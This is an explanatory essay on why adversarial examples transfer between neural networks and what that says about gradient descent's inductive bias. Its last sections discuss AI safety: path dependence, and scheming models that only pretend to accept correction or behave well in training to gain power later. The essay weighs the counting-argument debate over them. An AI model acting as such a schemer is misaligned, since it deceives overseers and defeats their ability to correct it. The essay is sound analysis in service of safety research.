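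The most robust ImageNet networks had similar representations even of images on which their predictions differed, so a drop in similarity on those images does not explain the disagreements. Three of the four measures gave slightly higher similarity for these images, and the neighbour measure differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

That left the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. Klabunde and colleagues removed it from the networks trained at ε = 3 and trained a new one on ordinary ImageNet pictures, keeping the other layers fixed. The new networks were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the originals, but they agreed with one another more than the originals did, and more than standard networks do, except for some pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. The researchers suggest that early layers settle before late ones, so the original final layers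 had stable inputs for too little of the training to converge.

The improvement also fits the contrast that Allen-Zhu and Li draw between deep networks and convex problems. Training a final layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so the starting weights matter much less. But the new layers also learned from ordinary images, while the old ones learned from adversarial images. Retraining the final layers of standard networks in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from retraining and how much from robust features.

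### Shared sensitivity

Robust networks also have more similar weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four standard and four robust ImageNet classifiers, with two convolutional networks and two transformers in each group. For each picture, they calculated how a small increase in each colour value would affect a network's loss, and marked the value +1 if the loss would rise, −1 if it would fall, and 0 if the effect would be negligible. The cosine similarity of the resulting maps was consistently positive between robust networks, but near zero between standard networks and between a standard network and a robust one.

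Transfer followed the same pattern. With a budget of 4/255, untargeted PGD on the standard ResNet-50 always fooled that network, but fooled the other standard networks on only 1.4–3.6% of pictures. Robust networks are hard to fool even directly, so their transfer rates have to be compared with the success rates of direct attacks. An attack on the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B on 13.6% of pictures, about a third of the 42.0% fooled by a direct attack on ViT-B. For the other pairs of robust networks, this ratio ranged from about a tenth to a quarter.

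Some of this transfer may come from easily confused pictures. All the networks classified the test pictures correctly, but if several barely did so for the same picture, almost any disturbance could make them misclassify it. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size would show how much of the transfer depends on shared directions. The similarity of the sensitivity maps suggests that at least some of it does.

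Differences in method partly explain why Wang and colleagues found unrelated sensitivity in standard networks while other studies found high transfer rates between them. Wang and colleagues compared standard networks only across architectures, using a small budget and a plain attack. Hwang and colleagues found a transfer rate of about two thirds between networks with the same architecture, at twice the budget. Across their 69 varied networks, the rate was about 15%.

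Standard networks are also so sensitive that an attack can transfer even if it overlaps only slightly with the second network's gradient. Changing every colour value of an ImageNet picture by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 12. If the cosine between this change and the second network's gradient is only 0.02, the change raises that network's loss, to a first approximation, as much as a direct attack of length 0.24 would. In Klabunde and colleagues' tests, a direct attack of length 0.25 lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 26.0%. A random change would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.02 is well above chance, though on most plots it would look like zero. An attack on a robust network needs a much larger overlap to have the same effect.

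Adversarial examples made on a robust network can transfer better to standard networks. With a budget of 16/255, plain PGD on the robust Swin-B fooled the four standard classifiers on 68–96% of pictures. The same attack on the standard ResNet-50 fooled the other three on only 3–9%. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' results, although Wang and colleagues warn that untargeted attacks with such a large budget may succeed partly by damaging the picture.

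Among the adversarially trained networks, transfer was strongest in a model that answers questions about pictures, where Wang and colleagues changed only the part that processes the image. Examples made on one robust version, FARE, caused wrong answers with another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, almost as often as attacking SimCLIP directly (12.8%). Both versions were made by adversarially training CLIP further, so part of their similarity may come from their common origin. But a common origin isn't enough for transfer, since examples made on CLIP itself never fooled either of them.

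### Model metamers

A network can also treat two inputs as the same when people see nothing in common between them, which is the opposite of an adversarial example. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such inputs by altering random noise until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a real picture. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so the network gives both inputs the same class. The researchers call the altered noise a model metamer.

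They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers made from the early layers but did little better than guessing on metamers made from the last layers. Many of these last-layer metamers looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with networks that recognise spoken words.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Sets of metamers that were easier for other networks were also easier for people. Each network therefore seems insensitive to differences that affect both other networks and people. This is strong evidence of idiosyncratic solutions only in how networks handle very unusual inputs, because networks that have little in common in how they respond to altered noise can still agree on most photographs.

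People and other networks recognised a network's metamers more often when that network had been adversarially trained. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the peculiar ways in which a network ignores differences. Replacing them with new peculiarities would not have made the metamers easier for other networks to recognise. Even so, people never recognised metamers from the last layers as well as natural pictures.

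Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce metamers that people recognised better. The correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. That version filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, while the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. So resistance to small changes doesn't by itself make a network treat inputs as people do.

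### Adversarial images and people

If networks and people use some of the same faint patterns, adversarial changes should influence people slightly too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, first tested this by showing people pictures very briefly. Each attack pushed a group of networks towards a wrong class, such as from dog to cat, by changing each pixel value by at most 32 out of 255. People chose the wrong class about 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the researchers turned the same change upside down before adding it. But changes this large might have covered parts of the picture that people needed to see.

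Later experiments used smaller changes and gave people unlimited time. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, for example an omelette. One version pushed the networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people said which looked more like a cat. Some trials asked about the truck instead, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the results. When changes were limited to 2 out of 255, people made the choice the attack predicted in 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network not used to make the pictures did so in 85.3%.

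The effect on people is small but reliable, with nearly 400 participants in each of these experiments. It grew with the budget and averaged about 6 percentage points over budgets from 2 to 16. Inattentive answers would pull the results towards 50%, though Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor. Pictures made with convolutional networks and with transformers both influenced people. When people had to choose between the two kinds, they preferred the transformer pictures, in which the changes followed the edges more closely.

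Earlier studies disagreed about whether people share networks' errors. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often predict a network's label, even for pictures that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) objected that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and that the limited choice of answers helped them. With better controls, people's agreement with the networks fell to near chance. The experiment with two versions of one picture is less open to this objection, because the changes were subtle and both versions had the same visible content.

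Robust networks produce a much larger effect. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small image changes made using standard networks left people's judgements highly stable, while changes in the same size range made using robust networks strongly disrupted those judgements and could steer people towards a chosen category. People were nearly as sensitive to these changes as the robust networks themselves. The stability found with standard networks doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because judgements can look stable despite a shift of two percentage points.

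Adversarial training thus makes an attack transfer better to people, much as it does to ViT and CLIP. But if most people see a different object in the altered picture, its true label has arguably changed, and a network that gives the new class may no longer be wrong.

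## How much does transfer tell us about gradient descent itself?

An adversarial example that fools two networks exploits something they have in common. This alone doesn't show that gradient descent finds shared solutions, because the networks could differ in nearly everything else, and what they share could come from the training data or the architecture.

### How much overlap does transfer need?

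Take two linear scorers, each of which classifies an image x correctly when its score is positive. The first computes u · x and the second v · x, where u and v are weight vectors of length 1. Let c = u · v be the cosine of the angle between them. The most efficient attack on the first scorer moves the image a distance ε directly against u. The second score then becomes

v · (x − εu) = v · x − cε

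The step lowers the first score by ε and the second by cε. Suppose the second score started at m, which is also the image's distance from the second scorer's boundary. Then the attack fools the second scorer once ε exceeds m/c.

For images with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, two unrelated weight vectors have a typical cosine of 1/√3072, or about 0.018. If the cosine is positive, a step must be about 55 times the margin m to transfer. When the cosine c is 0.3, a step of 3.3 times the margin is enough for every image with that margin to transfer. The two scorers are still mostly different, since only c², or 9%, of the squared length of v lies along u. On random inputs with no preferred direction, they would disagree 40% of the time, compared with 50% for scorers at right angles.

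Transfer tests often allow changes this large. The large changes that Liu and colleagues made to ImageNet pictures were 15 to 19 times the size of small ones that already fooled the source network every time. At that ratio, a cosine of about 0.06 would be enough for transfer between two linear scorers with equal margins. Real networks behave less regularly than linear scorers. When Liu and colleagues moved one picture steadily along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 switched between wrong and right answers several times before staying wrong.

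Still, the cosine matters in real networks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an experiment with 16 pairs of small convolutional networks for handwritten digits. The researchers trained eight pairs to have parallel gradients with respect to the image and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

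The formula also shows that transfer can fall while networks become more alike. If adversarial training made the margin four times as large and doubled the cosine, the necessary step m/c would double. Mądry and colleagues found less transfer between adversarially trained networks than between standard ones. But the gradients of their two architectures also became less correlated, so the larger margin probably doesn't fully explain the drop. In the more recent comparison of ImageNet classifiers, robust networks had more similar sensitivity maps than standard ones, so it is unsettled whether adversarial training increases or reduces this similarity.

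### What the data guarantee

Two classifiers can fit the same data even if an ordinary attack on one never fools the other. Suppose every image of one class is at the point (1, 1) and every image of the other class is at (−1, −1). The scorers u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) both classify every image correctly, and their cosine is zero. Moving an image from (1, 1) against u changes only its first coordinate, so the attack never fools v, however large the step. Moving the image diagonally towards (−1, −1) fools both scorers once it passes the origin.

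Charles and colleagues proved that all linear classifiers that fit the same data share at least one adversarial direction, but they also point out that many adversarial directions don't transfer. The data therefore guarantee a shared weakness, at least for linear classifiers, though an attack on one classifier won't necessarily find it.

Deep networks can also avoid most of the overlap. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained VGG-16 networks to have gradients unlike those of a reference network, and far fewer adversarial examples transferred between them. All the networks correctly classified a few randomly chosen pictures and relied on similar regions, such as a shark's eye and nose. So networks with the same architecture can solve the same task, apparently using similar parts of the image, and still have mostly different weaknesses.

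If the dataset alone determined a network's weaknesses, training for dissimilar gradients could not have removed so much of the transfer, so this result counts against the strongest reading of the non-robust feature account. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, quotes Ilyas and colleagues' suggestion that vulnerability is "a property of the dataset" and uses it to explain why adversarial examples transfer regardless of architecture.

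The same result is some of the better evidence for an inductive bias. Solutions with little overlap exist, and gradient descent can reach them when the loss rewards low overlap. Ordinary training ends at solutions that overlap more, so it must be biased towards them. But this bias need not come from gradient descent, since overlapping solutions might take up more of the weight space, as the volume view suggests.

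### Transfer between different learning methods

If adversarial examples also transfer to classifiers that never used gradient descent, then gradient descent is not necessary for transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five methods on handwritten digits:

- a neural network
- logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss
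- a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a large margin
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with stored training images and has no weights to train

Adversarial examples made on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Gradient descent's choice among many solutions can't explain this, because decision trees aren't trained by gradient descent and the two linear methods solve convex problems, in which the starting weights make little or no difference.

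The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which classifier they came from. In a separate test, Papernot and colleagues trained five copies of the network on five sets of 10,000 digits with no images in common. Examples made on one copy fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. The second test allowed somewhat larger changes to the images, but the results suggest that networks share weaknesses that other kinds of classifier don't have.

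However, most of the attacks used to compare methods changed pixel values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A tree that tests whether a background pixel is black could easily misclassify the image after such a change, whatever its direction. Much of the measured transfer to trees may therefore come from general damage to the image.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tests smaller changes. Adversarial examples made on a VGG-16 with ε = 4/255 were given to classifiers that receive a hand-designed summary of the picture rather than the pixels themselves. The summary records how strongly the edges in each small patch run in each of several directions. After a single-step attack, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 31.0% for a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and from 42.0% to 27.4%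 for a linear one.

The first of these drops is misleading, because Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on their training pictures. On pictures left out of training, the curved classifier scored only 33.4%. Most of its drop could mean that the altered pictures no longer matched the ones it had memorised. The linear classifier scored 41.3% on those pictures left out of training, so memorisation explains little of its drop. But it was trained with SGD, and Hsain and colleagues didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size. The result is good evidence that some adversarial changes still work when a classifier uses hand-designed features, and weaker evidence about learning without gradients.

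### Networks trained without gradients

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, trained classifiers to minimise the number of mistakes. This loss has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't affect it. They instead used a search that starts from random weights, tries changing a random selection of them one at a time, and keeps the change that removes the most mistakes. They used this search to train a linear classifier and a network with 20 hidden units, and compared them with a support vector machine and an ordinary network of the same size.

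The table gives each classifier's accuracy on two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, when an attack could change each pixel value by about 16/255:

| Source of the examples | Support vector machine | Ordinary network | Mistake-counting linear classifier | Mistake-counting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2% | 88.7% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 0.5% | 41.3% | 70.1% |
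| Ordinary network | 0% | 0.4% | 43.5% | 63.7% |
| Mistake-counting linear classifier | 76.0% | 86.0% | 0.8% | 84.5% |

Adversarial examples made for the support vector machine fooled the ordinary network almost every time, and vice versa. Both sets of examples also fooled the mistake-counting classifiers often, but much less often than that. The data and the size of the changes to the inputs were the same throughout, so the way a classifier learns evidently affects how much it shares the weaknesses of other classifiers.

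On handwritten digits, the gap nearly disappeared in one direction. Examples made on the ordinary network, with a much larger budget of 0.3, reduced the mistake-counting linear classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 16.1%. This was a larger drop than the network's own, from 100% to 31.0%. Examples made on the linear classifier barely transferred to the network, which still classified 98.5% correctly. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to outliers, which can tilt an ordinary classifier's boundary but count as only one mistake each in theirs. CIFAR-10 probably has more outliers than the digits.

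The cosine example suggests that transfer could be so lopsided because the noisier classifier has a smaller margin. Suppose the mistake-counting classifier's weights are v = 0.3u plus a random remainder from the starting weights that is at right angles to both u and the image. If the image's score under u is m, its score under v is 0.3m. A step of size m against u brings both scores to zero, but a step against v has to be 3.3 times as long to fool u, even though the cosine is the same in both directions.

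Xue and colleagues' results also give direct evidence of idiosyncratic solutions. The gradient-free search for a mistake-counting linear classifier ended at a different solution each time, and those solutions made different errors. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, one run scored 30.7%, and a majority vote of 32 runs scored 39.7%. Voting raised the support vector machine's accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.2%.

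We can't attribute the difference to gradient descent, though, because the mistake-counting networks differ from ordinary ones in their loss and nonlinear function as well as their training method. *Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also tested a network that had the ordinary loss and ReLU units but was trained by the gradient-free search. Direct PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of both this network and the gradient-trained ones to nearly 0%, while the mistake-counting networks kept 31%. So a network can be vulnerable without gradient training, and the loss seems to explain most of the resistance. But a direct attack doesn't show whether this network is vulnerable to the same input changes as one trained with gradients.

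Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, kept the architecture and the loss fixed and changed only how the network updates its weights. Ordinary training computes the gradient by sending the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights instead. In large networks, its updates are more than 80 degrees from the true gradient in most layers. Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks still fooled networks trained by feedback alignment, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

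In the other direction, examples transferred on CIFAR-10 but not on digits. The failure on digits is weak evidence, because Akrout computed these attacks with the random feedback weights too, and they didn't fool even the network they were computed on. Its accuracy stayed at about 97% with a perturbation budget of 1, which is large enough to turn any digit into any other, so the search for adversarial examples must have failed. Transfer therefore doesn't require precise gradients. But feedback alignment still lowers the loss through many small, roughly downhill steps, so it is closer to a crude version of gradient descent than to an alternative.

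### Separating data, architecture and optimiser

To measure each cause's contribution, we would have to change one and hold the others fixed. As for the data, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) concludes that training the source network on a shifted distribution of images makes its gradients less similar to those of other networks. Similarly, in the early experiment on handwritten digits, transfer fell when two networks trained on different halves of the collection.

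Architecture affects transfer beyond the usual differences between families. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) repeatedly mutated network designs, trained them on CIFAR-10, and selected partly for gradients that pointed away from those of a ResNet-34. The resulting networks also resisted adversarial examples made on ResNet-18, VGG, DenseNet and SqueezeNet, which were not used in the selection. Some of the transfer between well-known networks may therefore come from similarities in how people design them.

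The loss that gradient descent minimises matters. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) added a term that encourages hidden layers to mix the representations of different classes. In plots of attack gradients, two standard networks formed matching clusters, but two networks trained with the extra term did not. This is a visual comparison, not a measured transfer rate. If the pattern holds up, gradient descent can produce either aligned or unaligned networks, depending on the loss.

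Changing the optimiser also changes transfer, but the effect is harder to interpret. *Going Further* (2023) found that on most receiving networks, examples transferred best when the source network was saved soon after a reduction in the step size, rather than at the end of training. Transfer was better still from source networks trained with SAM, which looks for flat regions of the loss. A flatter source network may have more in common with other networks, or transferable examples may just be easier to find on it. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* treats the source network's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the receiving network's as separate factors, and only gradient similarity concerns shared solutions.

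A proper control would compare networks trained by gradient descent with networks found by guess and check, the random search for weights. Both groups would share one architecture and one training set, and researchers would match them for accuracy and margin. They would then measure how often adversarial examples transfer within each group and between the two. If transfer were as common among the guess-and-check networks as among the trained ones, the data and the architecture would be enough to explain it. If it were much less common, gradient descent would be part of the explanation.

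Drawing random networks until one fits the training labels is feasible only on small tasks. If a random network had a 50% chance of getting each of 32 labels right, independently, it would take about four billion draws to find one that fits them all. A gradient-free search on the ordinary loss can handle more data, but it has its own inductive bias, as the mistake-counting classifiers illustrate.

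### What the attack selects

A transfer rate describes the examples that an attack found, which may not be typical of a network's weaknesses. The same ResNet-18 can yield examples that mostly transfer or, with Nakkiran's search, examples that almost never do. Attacking several networks together makes transfer more common. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted examples on four of five ImageNet networks at once, the remaining network classified at most 6% of them correctly. Examples made on single networks transferred less often, even though the changes to the images were about a third larger. Both tests used the same networks, so the difference can't be explained by how much their solutions had in common.

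High transfer can also come from a common origin, as with fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, or from training one model on another's outputs. Papernot and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 800 answers from a classifier hosted by Amazon, then used it to make examples that the Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the time. Because the substitute learned from that classifier's answers, the result is not evidence that independent training runs find shared solutions.

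The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that transfer doesn't even settle whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. If networks learn the same non-robust features, their adversarial examples should transfer. But networks trained on the same task could also acquire the same bugs, much as two students can leave a lesson with the same misconception. Transfer is also unreliable, which fits bugs better than features. Casper thinks adversarial examples are mostly features, but he bases this on other evidence, mainly the experiment in which networks learned from relabelled adversarial images.

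The best reply is that the feature view predicts transfer, while the bug view merely allows it. If transfer had a 90% probability on the feature view and 50% on the bug view, observing it should multiply the odds of the feature view by 1.8. The details of transfer are stronger evidence than its existence. Networks often make the same mistake even when the attacker picks the wrong class at random. Standard adversarial examples, many of which transfer, can also teach a new network to classify real photographs, while Nakkiran's non-transferring ones teach it almost nothing. A shared bug would explain why networks make the same mistakes, but not why training on those mistakes helps a new network classify real photographs correctly.

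Much of this reply relies on the relabelling experiments, which Casper already counts in favour of features. He therefore seems right that a transfer rate alone is weak evidence, though his critics can fairly say that the pattern of transfer is stronger. The dispute matters less for gradient descent than it might seem, because networks could get either a shared feature or a shared bug from the data, whatever method trained them.

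### What each observation would lead us to expect

The table compares the main observations with three possibilities. If solutions are fully shared, two networks compute the same function, even on altered images. If solutions are fully idiosyncratic, two networks have no more in common than chance, apart from their answers on ordinary images. Partly shared solutions are anything in between, a hypothesis so loose that it fits every row. Some rows compare different architectures, which probably have less in common than two runs of the same one.

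| Observation | Expected if fully shared? | Expected if partly shared? | Expected if fully idiosyncratic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two thirds of examples transfer between ResNet-50 runs with different starting weights | No, nearly all should | Yes | No, few should |
| A ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 fooled by the same targeted example choose the same wrong class 63% of the time | No, they should always agree | Yes | No, about 11% would be chance |
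| Gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles | No | Yes, if the overlap is small | Yes |
| Targeted examples made on one ImageNet network produce the chosen class in another 0–4% of the time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted examples made on four ImageNet networks produce the chosen class in a fifth 11–46% of the time | No, nearly all should | Yes | No |
| A deliberate search finds examples that fool one network and almost never transfer | No | Yes | Yes |
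| Changes to pixels transfer between seeds, but changes to hidden layers mostly don't | Yes, because hidden units have no common order | Yes | No, pixel changes should fail too |
| Adversarially trained networks have less correlated gradients than standard ones in Mądry and colleagues' test | No, both kinds should match perfectly | Yes | No, neither kind should be correlated |

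## What does the answer change for AI safety?

Developers often want to apply what they learn from one trained network to another, such as one from a later stage of the same run or from a new run with slightly different settings. How safely they can do this depends on how similar the networks are. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes. With high path dependence, what a network learns early in training affects the final network, and small changes to the training procedure can change how it behaves on unusual inputs. With low path dependence, similar procedures produce nearly the same network, whatever each run learned first.

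### Early checks and consistent outcomes

In one example, a network can develop either of two components, C or D, but not both. A network with C accepts correction from people, while one with D only pretends to. An early feature, A, helps C develop, and another, B, helps D. If the component that develops first stays in place, a check partway through training shows whether the finished network will accept correction, and developers can make this more likely by encouraging A. But a more powerful component might develop late in training and destroy whichever of the two is there. Finding C partway through would then not show whether the finished network accepts correction.

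High path dependence makes early checks and corrections more useful, especially if the finished network is too complicated to examine. But two laboratories that use roughly the same training procedure may get different results, so a safe model from one is weak evidence that the other's is safe. Laboratories might have to copy a safe procedure exactly. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that this could be less of a problem if the changes that made a model unsafe also made it less capable, since a laboratory would probably notice the lost capability.

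If training has low path dependence, a single run is typical of the rest, but the effects of early corrections tend to fade as training continues. Developers who disliked the typical outcome would have to change the data or the inductive bias of the whole training method.

Testing more training runs only partly makes up for inconsistency between them. If one run in a hundred produced a model with a dangerous trait, a laboratory that tested 20 runs would have an 82% chance of missing it.

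Real networks need not be at either extreme, because persistence over time and similarity between runs are separate properties. Image classifiers show some persistence and some similarity. Well before training ends, the order of the data stops affecting which valley a run will end in, yet separate runs share most of their errors.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, also objects to treating path dependence as one property. The term covers three different questions: whether a new seed changes the result, whether a slightly different procedure would change it, and whether it matters that SGD has to build a network step by step. The 100 BERT runs, for example, show that the seed can change how a model handles unusual sentences. This isn't evidence that building the network step by step matters, because networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data would vary too.

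Similar losses are not good evidence that separately trained networks found the same solution either. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, kh attributes the similarity to the law of large numbers and denies that gradient descent finds the best possible weights. Similarly, two people who each toss a coin 10,000 times will both get about 50% heads, even though their sequences of tosses are unrelated.

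Even if nearly all random starts reach the same solution, a small deliberate change to training may lead to a different one. A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's essay gives the example of a small ReLU network trained on toy data. Penalizing the size of the weights for only about the first 100 steps gave the network a different decision boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The reader argues that an outcome with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ is only about 50 bits away, meaning 50 halvings of the possibilities, and that a simple intervention can supply that much selection. Another reader agreed that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, since ordinary runs would still all reach the same solution. The distinction matters for safety because, if only deliberate changes affect the outcome, developers can get consistent results and still steer them, provided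 that they know which change to make.

The training method probably also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect what it is trained on next, so an early difference between runs can grow. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) leans slightly towards low path dependence overall, but notes that reinforcement learning runs with the same setup sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing.

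### The counting argument about scheming

Inductive bias matters most for safety when two models behave identically in training but for different reasons. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins will do well, and so will one whose goal is the reward itself. But a model whose goal is to maximise paperclips or staples could also do well if it understood its situation and expected good behaviour to bring it power later. Far more goals produce good behaviour this way than directly. If SGD is equally likely to end at any goal that earns a high reward, it will probably produce a schemer.

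Carlsmith does not rely on this strict version, because SGD may favour one kind of model over another. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, counting restaurants is a poor way to predict where he will eat. Training could also overcome a very large difference in numbers. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of goals still possible, a hundred steps would be enough, and a large training run may have over a million.

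He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so unless there is good reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. This version assumes only that we don't know which kind of model SGD prefers. Partly on this basis, he estimates a probability of scheming of about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model on long real-world tasks, and the model is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation.

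Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training sums perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other sum, but real networks learn to add. Limits on what networks can represent don't explain this, because Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers that fit the training set but did badly on new data. With two classes, these classifiers reached less than 53% accuracy on test data, compared with 98.5% for an ordinary run.

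So SGD is more likely to find some functions than others, and Belrose and Pope see no reason why it should be equally likely to find every goal. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with paperclips or staples without changing anything else. In their view, a network learns patterns of behaviour, and goals are just people's summaries of those patterns. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% assumes that the model already has coherent goals and understands its situation, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

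Hubinger and others answer that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or weight settings that implement a function, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose programs are 100 bits long and anything after the last instruction has no effect. If a rule for addition needs 30 bits, the other 70 can take any values, so 2⁷⁰ programs add correctly. If memorising the training sums needs 80 bits, only 20 are free, so at most 2²⁰ programs memorise them, including all the different ways of handling other sums. Programs that generalise are therefore at least 2⁵⁰ times as common as programs that memorise.

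In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes applies the same idea to goals. A program that leaves its goal to whatever bits happen to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so more programs have arbitrary goals. In the 100-bit example, if specifying the intended goal took 20 extra bits, programs with that goal would be about a million times rarer.

This repaired argument works only if SGD behaves roughly like a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data, as the volume view proposes. That assumption fails for at least some wide, shallow models. The goal must also be able to vary separately from the rest of the network, and the model must already be capable of scheming. Without that capability, an arbitrary goal would lead to bad behaviour in training, and SGD would remove it. Byrnes accepts that the model must already be capable of scheming, and says that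 counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it, though perhaps only very slightly.

Belrose and Pope's argument works only if the bias that makes networks generalise also works against scheming. A network's success on new sums doesn't show this, because a schemer would also add correctly. They give two more specific reasons. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming involves. The second is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The first reason is weaker for current models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

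The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They write on the book's website that an AI may not pursue what it was trained to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers no testable theory. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues as evidence that training is less arbitrary than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to seek it, although countless other rules would also have fitted those games. Byrnes replies that such a simple agent can't scheme, so the experiment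 doesn't test the case in which every goal leads to good behaviour.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the disagreement to an older puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. If we choose the two points where it crosses the circle at random, the chance is 1/3. If we choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2. If we choose the midpoint of the part inside the circle at random, the chance is 1/4. Likewise, a "random goal" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose the goal.

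A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing goals, unless specific information about them was built in. The essay's author replies with an example from biology. Of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. But legs are common among real animals of that intelligence, because natural selection favours them. Training data also contain a lot of specific information about what people want, so the rarity of friendly goals before training is weak evidence of how common they are afterwards. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train models.

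Carlsmith's view implies that high path dependence makes scheming more likely. His best guess is that a direct comparison of finished models favours those that don't scheme, because scheming requires extra reasoning. He therefore thinks schemers would most likely arise when SGD happens to produce a suitable goal early and then fails to replace it. High path dependence also makes early checks more informative, however. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks deceptive models are the default outcome of machine learning, and argues this for both high and low path dependence.

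### Will learned functions keep their irregularities?

A model can also be unsafe without a hidden goal if the function it has learned goes wrong on unusual inputs. Suppose an AI system uses a learned function to score how good actions are, and searches a vast number of actions for the one with the highest score. The function may correctly score nearly every action people would think of, but the search may find a rare action that the function wrongly scores highly.

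In 2018, two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether training could remove such errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles in the learned function", like those that adversarial examples expose, and did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He thought we could assume that gradient descent was neutral, but not that an optimiser powerful enough to learn the intended boundary exactly would be. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work.

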